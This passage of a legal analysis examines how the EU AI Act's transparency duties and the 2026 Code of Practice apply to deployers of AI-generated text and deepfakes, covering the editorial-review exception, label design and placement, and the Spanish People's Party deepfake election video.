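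The rule follows from the Act, because the editor never reviewed the text that readers now see. Its limits are less clear, because the European Commission first refers to AI that modifies, supplements or reformulates approved content, and then only to "substantive" intervention. Software that corrects a comma should be harmless, but a tool that tests different AI-written headlines is riskier, since a headline can change what readers take from a story.

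The rule is hardest on publishers that use AI to adapt articles for different groups of readers, because an editor would have to check each version. If a newspaper's website generates a summary at one reader's request and shows it only to that reader, the summary resembles the private chatbot answer that the Commission exempts. If the website stores the summary and shows it to everyone, the newspaper has published it.

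### What the Code asks of signatories

Commitment 4 of the Code divides signatories into two groups. Media service providers, as the European Media Freedom Act defines them, may rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards if they are subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation. All other signatories need an internal policy that gives the name, role and contact details of the person with editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff that ensure review before publication. They must also publish contact details for whoever holds responsibility. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes the policy as a commitment for all signatories, but the Code requires it only of the second group.

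Neither group has to record the review of each text. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), the first draft of the Code, required such a record in Measure 5.3, with the date of review and approval and a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) dropped both details but still called for "minimal documentation" that texts had been reviewed. The final Code replaced this with the policy and states that signatories need not document individual reviews.

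The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists had opposed the records. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), they called Measure 5.3 an "unacceptable formalisation" of editorial work. They feared that it would let governments supervise editorial decisions indirectly, and argued that it conflicted with constitutional press freedom and weakened the journalistic exemptions in data protection law. They wanted the law to presume that media with legal responsibility for their content also exercise editorial control.

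The final Code includes much of what the unions wanted, but not that presumption. A newspaper may use its existing procedures, but they must cover AI-generated text. If they allow such text to be published without any human check, being a media company does not exempt the newspaper from labelling it.

### The dispute over the exception

Publishers defend the exception because readers already have someone to hold accountable. For example, a newspaper that prints a false accusation cannot escape a libel claim by blaming its software. EMMA and ENPA (2025), the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, supported clear labels on synthetic content but argued that this should not stop editorial teams from using AI if a human properly reviews the result and it falls under legal or editorial responsibility. The Swedish and Norwegian unions add that press ethics apply whatever tools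 a journalist uses.

In the joint letter that the EBU and ACT signed, broadcasters also warned that people will stop noticing labels that appear everywhere (EBU, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*, 2026). The letter was about deepfakes, but the concern applies to text as well. If every article that AI had helped to write carried a label, readers could not tell which ones a person had checked.

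Piasecki and colleagues object to the exception because they think readers are entitled to know who or what wrote an article, even an accurate one. Readers may trust some authors more than others, and fact-checking an article does not change its author. They also point out that media organisations exercise some editorial control over everything they publish, so a broad exception would leave very little text subject to the duty. They would therefore apply the exception only if a journalist had "sufficiently transformed" the AI's text, and not merely paraphrased it.

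The objection is good, but the proposed test does not fit the Act. The exception applies to "AI-generated content" that has undergone review, so it covers content that is still AI-generated afterwards. If a journalist had transformed the text so thoroughly that it no longer counted as AI-generated, the publisher would not need an exception. Only the legislature could adopt the test the researchers want. The evidence about readers is also limited. The Dutch experiment was small, and *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored how readers perceive the disclosures newsrooms use.

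People who accept the exception in principle may still doubt that the review takes place. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) distinguishes formal editorial responsibility from effective control, which requires the ability to inspect and influence the decisions that matter. An editor who approves 200 AI-generated items in a shift is formally responsible for all of them but probably checks few. Under the Guidelines, the exception would not cover the unchecked items, but readers could not tell which ones they were.

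Outside researchers would also struggle to tell whether an unlabelled article should have been labelled. In *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), the project description for its newsroom study, the Media and Journalism Research Center explains that such an article may be the work of a person, fall outside the duty or qualify for the exception. The centre considers AI-text detection too unreliable to determine which applies, and it makes no findings on compliance. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), an audit of 250,000 articles, looked for signs of AI and found that its use in opinion pieces at leading national newspapers had risen from 0% in 2022 to 3–4% in 2025. Such figures can suggest a trend, but they cannot show whether an editor checked a particular article. The audit recommends that reporters log their use of AI and that outside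 contributors declare theirs.

Unlike a researcher, an authority can ask the publisher for evidence. A publisher that relies on the exception would be wise to record who approved the text and when, and to keep the approved version. Many publishing systems store this information anyway, and the first draft of the Code required nearly the same records. The unions had good reason to resist making them compulsory for the press, since an authority that inspects them may learn how a newsroom works. But the final Code also does not require them from signatories outside the media, such as listed companies and lifestyle websites. Press freedom does not justify that concession, and these organisations often lack the press councils and professional codes that make the exception easier to defend for newspapers.

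## Labelling under the code of practice: its drafting, the label and the first months in force

Article 50(5) requires a deployer's disclosure to be clear, distinguishable, accessible and timely, but does not specify what the label should look like or where it should go. Section 2 of the Code turns these requirements into instructions for each medium.

### Drafting and approval

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office facilitated the work. The European Commission set up one working group for the providers' section and another for the deployers' section, each with independent chairs and vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired the deployers' group, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan as vice-chairs. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared on 17 December 2025 and drew on 187 written submissions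 and three workshops. The second draft followed on 5 March 2026, after comments from hundreds of participants, the member states and members of the European Parliament. The final Code came out on 10 June.

The chairs left the meaning of "deepfake" and the scope of the exceptions to the Guidelines, which the Commission was writing at the same time. The Commission finished the Guidelines on 20 July, and organisations that wanted to be on the first list of signatories had to sign by 27 July, so they had only a week to check the final Guidelines and work out which of their content the Code would cover.

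Signatures took effect only if the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate, which they did. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, following the Code would have had less legal and supervisory value without that finding. The Commission could also have replaced an inadequate code with common rules for every deployer.

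### What changed between the drafts

The three versions differ most in how much they require of deployers:

| | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of AI use | Icon must separate "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" | Optional wording | "Generated" or "modified" encouraged |
| Letters | "AI" or a translation such as "KI" | "AI" | "AI", unless national language law prevents it |
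| Contrast | No figure | At least 4.5:1 | No figure, but visible against any background |
| Recorded video | Opening notice or constant icon | Short videos: constant icon; long videos: start and intervals | Start, after interruptions, and at intervals where possible |
| Long audio | Start, middle and end | Start, middle and end | Start, after interruptions, and at intervals where appropriate |
| Text | Any fixed place, even after the last sentence | Top of the text | Top of the text |
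| Staff training | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Channel for reporting errors | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |

The largest change was dropping the two-level classification. Bontcheva and colleagues had defined "AI-assisted" broadly enough to include beauty filters that change a person's apparent age and noise removal that makes an interviewee seem to be somewhere else. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) presents the deletion as part of making the text more flexible and compliance less burdensome. The chairs gave a legal reason in the second draft, explaining that they had made anything beyond the Act's requirements voluntary.

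That reason is sound for the classification, because Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, but not how much of it. It also holds for training. It is less convincing for the minimum contrast between letters and their background, a ratio that runs from 1:1 for invisible text to 21:1 for black on white. Article 50(5) already requires a legible label, so a minimum figure would have clarified when a label is legible without adding a new duty. The figure remains only indirectly, through the web accessibility guidelines that the Code encourages signatories to follow.

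Although the drafters loosened some rules, the final Code is stricter than the first draft on two points. The first draft required only a single notice at the start of a recorded video, and it allowed the label on an article to come after the last sentence.

### Signing, and staying outside

An organisation that signs Section 2 accepts all of its commitments. It can withdraw by letter, but then loses the benefits of signing. In the Code, "will" marks what signatories must do and what authorities will monitor, while "encouraged" and "may" mark what is optional. Adding the word "generated" to the letters "AI" is optional, so a signatory that uses the letters alone has kept its commitment.

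Signatories get more focused supervision and perhaps a lower fine in return for signing the code, but no immunity. According to the objectives of the providers' section, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The same must be true for deployers, since nothing in the Act gives a code greater force for them than for providers.

The European Commission expects different national authorities to assess a non-signatory's methods individually, so a retailer that advertises in ten countries might have to explain the same label more than once. The gap analysis that the Commission recommends would make these explanations easier. For example, a magazine that prints "computer-generated image" in the caption would compare its label with the Code's, which is the letters "AI" on the picture itself. It would need to show that readers notice the caption as quickly as they would the letters,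 and that they understand "computer-generated" to mean AI.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed Section 2, according to the European Commission. Another 47 had signed only the section for providers. The deployers that signed include large companies such as Lufthansa, Iberdrola and Bulgari, and public bodies such as the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania. They also include many Lithuanian and Greek news outlets, such as Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia. Many others are advertising and communications firms, though the count slightly overstates their presence because McCann and Universal Media each account for seven entries through their local offices.

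Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers but not the one for deployers. If one of them published a deepfake in its own advertising, it would have to show by other means that the label was adequate. The same applies to nearly every business in Europe, since the 219 signatories are a tiny share of the organisations that might publish a deepfake or an unreviewed AI-written article.

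### The icon and the tests behind it

Signatories can use the free EU icon or design an equivalent label. The icon has three versions: "AI" with "GENERATED" for content made entirely by AI, "AI" with "MODIFIED" for content that AI has partly changed, and a basic "AI" to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. The first two versions bring back the two-level classification in a simpler, voluntary form.

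It returned because of user tests in several member states. The European Commission reports in the Code's annex that participants noticed all the designs well, but that versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. Participants said that explicit wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The annex gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference, so it is hard to judge how much the extra word helps until the study is published, as promised. Even so, it is odd that the Code only encourages signatories to include the wording that worked best.

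The tests also covered trust and the perception of authenticity, but the annex reports no separate results for whether a label changes what people believe about the person or event shown. People must notice a label before it can change their beliefs, but noticing it does not guarantee that change. A viewer could recognise that a politician's confession is artificial and still think worse of the politician afterwards.

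The English abbreviation is another weak point. The first draft would have let a German publisher write "KI" and a Spanish one "IA", the abbreviations their readers know. The final Code requires "AI" unless national language law rules it out, which makes the label uniform across the Union. Under the Guidelines, however, the foreseeable audience, including any children in it, must easily understand the disclosure. A publisher with many older readers would be wise to add a few words in their language next to the icon.

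### Where the label goes

The Code requires a label that people recognise immediately, without clicking, and that remains long enough for them to notice it. The details depend on the medium:

- **Images:** The icon goes on the picture, for instance in the top right corner, where no other element covers it. An overlay added by a website is acceptable if it appears to be part of the picture, but it may disappear when someone downloads the file.
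- **Video:** The icon appears at the start, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Code encourages signatories to show it throughout the deepfake. A spoken notice can supplement the icon but cannot replace it.
- **Audio:** A short spoken disclaimer comes at the beginning, with reminders after interruptions and, where appropriate, at regular intervals. If the listener has a screen, such as a phone or car display, the icon must appear there too.
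- **Text:** The icon goes above the text, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning. If AI produced only one part, the publisher may label only that part. For a few words, a notice beside them or at the start of the session is enough.

The Code allows the spoken disclaimer to be in English even if the recording is in another language. This is even riskier than using the English letters, because a listener who does not understand the sentence has no familiar abbreviation to fall back on. Signatories may instead use a distinctive sound, provided that they explain it to the public, but it would not disclose anything to listeners who have not learned to recognise it.

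The labelling rule is easier to meet for deepfakes used only inside an organisation. For example, a company that uses an AI avatar of its chief executive to congratulate staff can put the notice on the intranet page, as long as employees see it before they play the video.

### A ten-minute video with one break

Suppose a pension fund publishes a ten-minute video in which an AI replica of its director explains a reform. The video has an advertising break after five minutes. The replica appears throughout, so the whole video is a deepfake. The fund must show the icon at the start and again when the video resumes after the break.

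Those two appearances are the minimum. The Code also requires the icon at regular intervals "where possible", but does not say how long the intervals should be. A fund that can display the icon twice will struggle to explain why it could not do so more often. At two-minute intervals, the icon would appear six times: at the start, two and four minutes in, after the break, and two and four minutes after that. Each appearance has to last long enough for an ordinary viewer to notice it, so half a second would be too short.

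Even if the icon appears six times, someone could cut an unlabelled 30-second clip from the third minute. The Code gives screenshots and clips as a reason for repeating the icon, but only a permanent icon covers all of them. It is also the simplest solution for a video with a single speaker and an empty corner. If the fund released the soundtrack as a podcast, it would need a spoken disclaimer at the start and another after the break.

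### Checks, corrections and platform tools

Signatories must have internal processes and documents, proportionate to their size and resources, that specify how they label. Those that regularly publish deepfakes or unreviewed AI text should also have a process for checking that the labels are in place. Media companies can rely on existing procedures that meet these requirements. Staff and outside contractors who handle labels need to know about the duty, although formal training is optional.

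When someone reports a missing or incorrect label and gives reasons, the signatory must review the case and correct any infringement without undue delay. The Code only encourages signatories to provide a channel for such reports, whereas the first draft required a confidential and secure one. A reader who sees an unlabelled deepfake on a small advertising agency's website may therefore find no obvious place to report it, and without a report the agency's duty to correct it would not arise.

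Platforms can make labelling easier. Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act mentions prominent marking by very large platforms and an easy-to-use function that lets users indicate deceptive images, audio and video. The Code encourages signatory platforms to build a compliant label into their upload pages. Deployers should check how the label appears to viewers before relying on it, because ticking a box on the upload page is not itself a disclosure.

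Content often passes through several companies before anyone sees it. The European Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps so that the label still reaches the audience, for instance by using contracts that require distributors to keep it. A studio that sells a deepfake advertisement to broadcasters could require them not to crop out the corner with the icon.

### The Spanish People's Party video

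Spain's election campaign soon provided a difficult case. On 21 October 2026, five weeks before the general election, the conservative People's Party, then in opposition, posted a video in which AI replicas of people linked to the governing Socialists made fabricated confessions of wrongdoing. Those depicted included the prime minister's wife Begoña Gómez, the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and four others (Barrionuevo, 2026, *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE con confesiones fabricadas*). Gómez and Zapatero have denied any wrongdoing in the investigations to which the video alluded.

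The video did have a label, a note at the bottom in tiny, nearly transparent type, according to Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report of 23 October. By 28 October the video had about 1.4 million views on X, according to Token Runner's *The Small Print* (2026), in addition to the more than 700,000 that the press had already reported on Instagram and TikTok.

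The party is very probably a deployer, because it is an organisation and an election campaign is not a personal activity. If an outside agency made the video, the party might argue that the agency decided how to use AI. That would be hard to believe, since the whole idea depended on AI replicas, and the party published the video on its own accounts and defended it.

Whether the video is evidently satirical is less certain. El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026) reported that the party invoked a right to satire. The line in that headline, roughly "if taking kickbacks is for lefties, I'm a lefty", supports the party, because people do not usually admit wrongdoing in a slogan. But the video used realistic faces and voices, appeared on a party's official channels and referred to real investigations. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, said that people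 unused to AI could easily mistake it for reality. López belongs to the government that the video attacked, but on the Commission's strict reading of "evidently", such confusion would be a good reason to require the standard label.

Satire allows a lighter disclosure, but even that must be clear and distinguishable, and under the Guidelines a label fails this test if viewers can easily overlook it under normal conditions. Most people watch such videos on a phone, often for a few seconds, and tiny, almost transparent letters are easy to miss. If the description is accurate, the party's label did not meet Article 50(5), even if the video was satire. With the contrast figure from the second draft, an authority could have measured the letters instead of arguing about them. The party is not on the list of signatories, so it would have to justify the label directly under the Act.

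Earlier, between 14 and 17 October, the party's national and Madrid accounts published three AI images and a video of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, without a label, according to *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026). In one image Sánchez kisses a former minister, in a parody of a photograph that the Socialists had used in their campaign. The party's best defence of that image is that nobody would mistake it for a real photograph, so it is not a deepfake. If it is a deepfake, it needed a label even though it is satire.

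### What the authorities and courts did

The Socialists complained to Spain's Central Electoral Board, which turned them down on 19 November. El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026) reports that the Board dismissed the complaint, whereas according to the summary of El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE* (2026), the Board declared it inadmissible. The difference matters because a body that finds a complaint inadmissible normally does not decide whether it was justified.

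Leire Díez, a former Socialist party member whose likeness appeared in the video, alleged impersonation in the civil courts. Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) reported that a Madrid court had summoned the People's Party to a conciliation hearing, which is an attempt to reach a settlement. Such a summons does not mean that the court considered the claim well founded.

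Gómez also brought a complaint, which a judge rejected. According to *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026), the judge found that the video did not amount to harassment and noted that Gómez had continued to take part in the Socialist campaign. The article's headline presents the decision as protecting electoral satire. The article appeared on 3 December, four days after the election.

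None of these outcomes shows that the label was adequate. A video that falls short of harassment can still need a legible notice, and a ruling that protects satire under national law does not settle what Article 50(4) requires of satire. A complaint to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 remains possible, and the authority could examine the label's size, contrast and duration.
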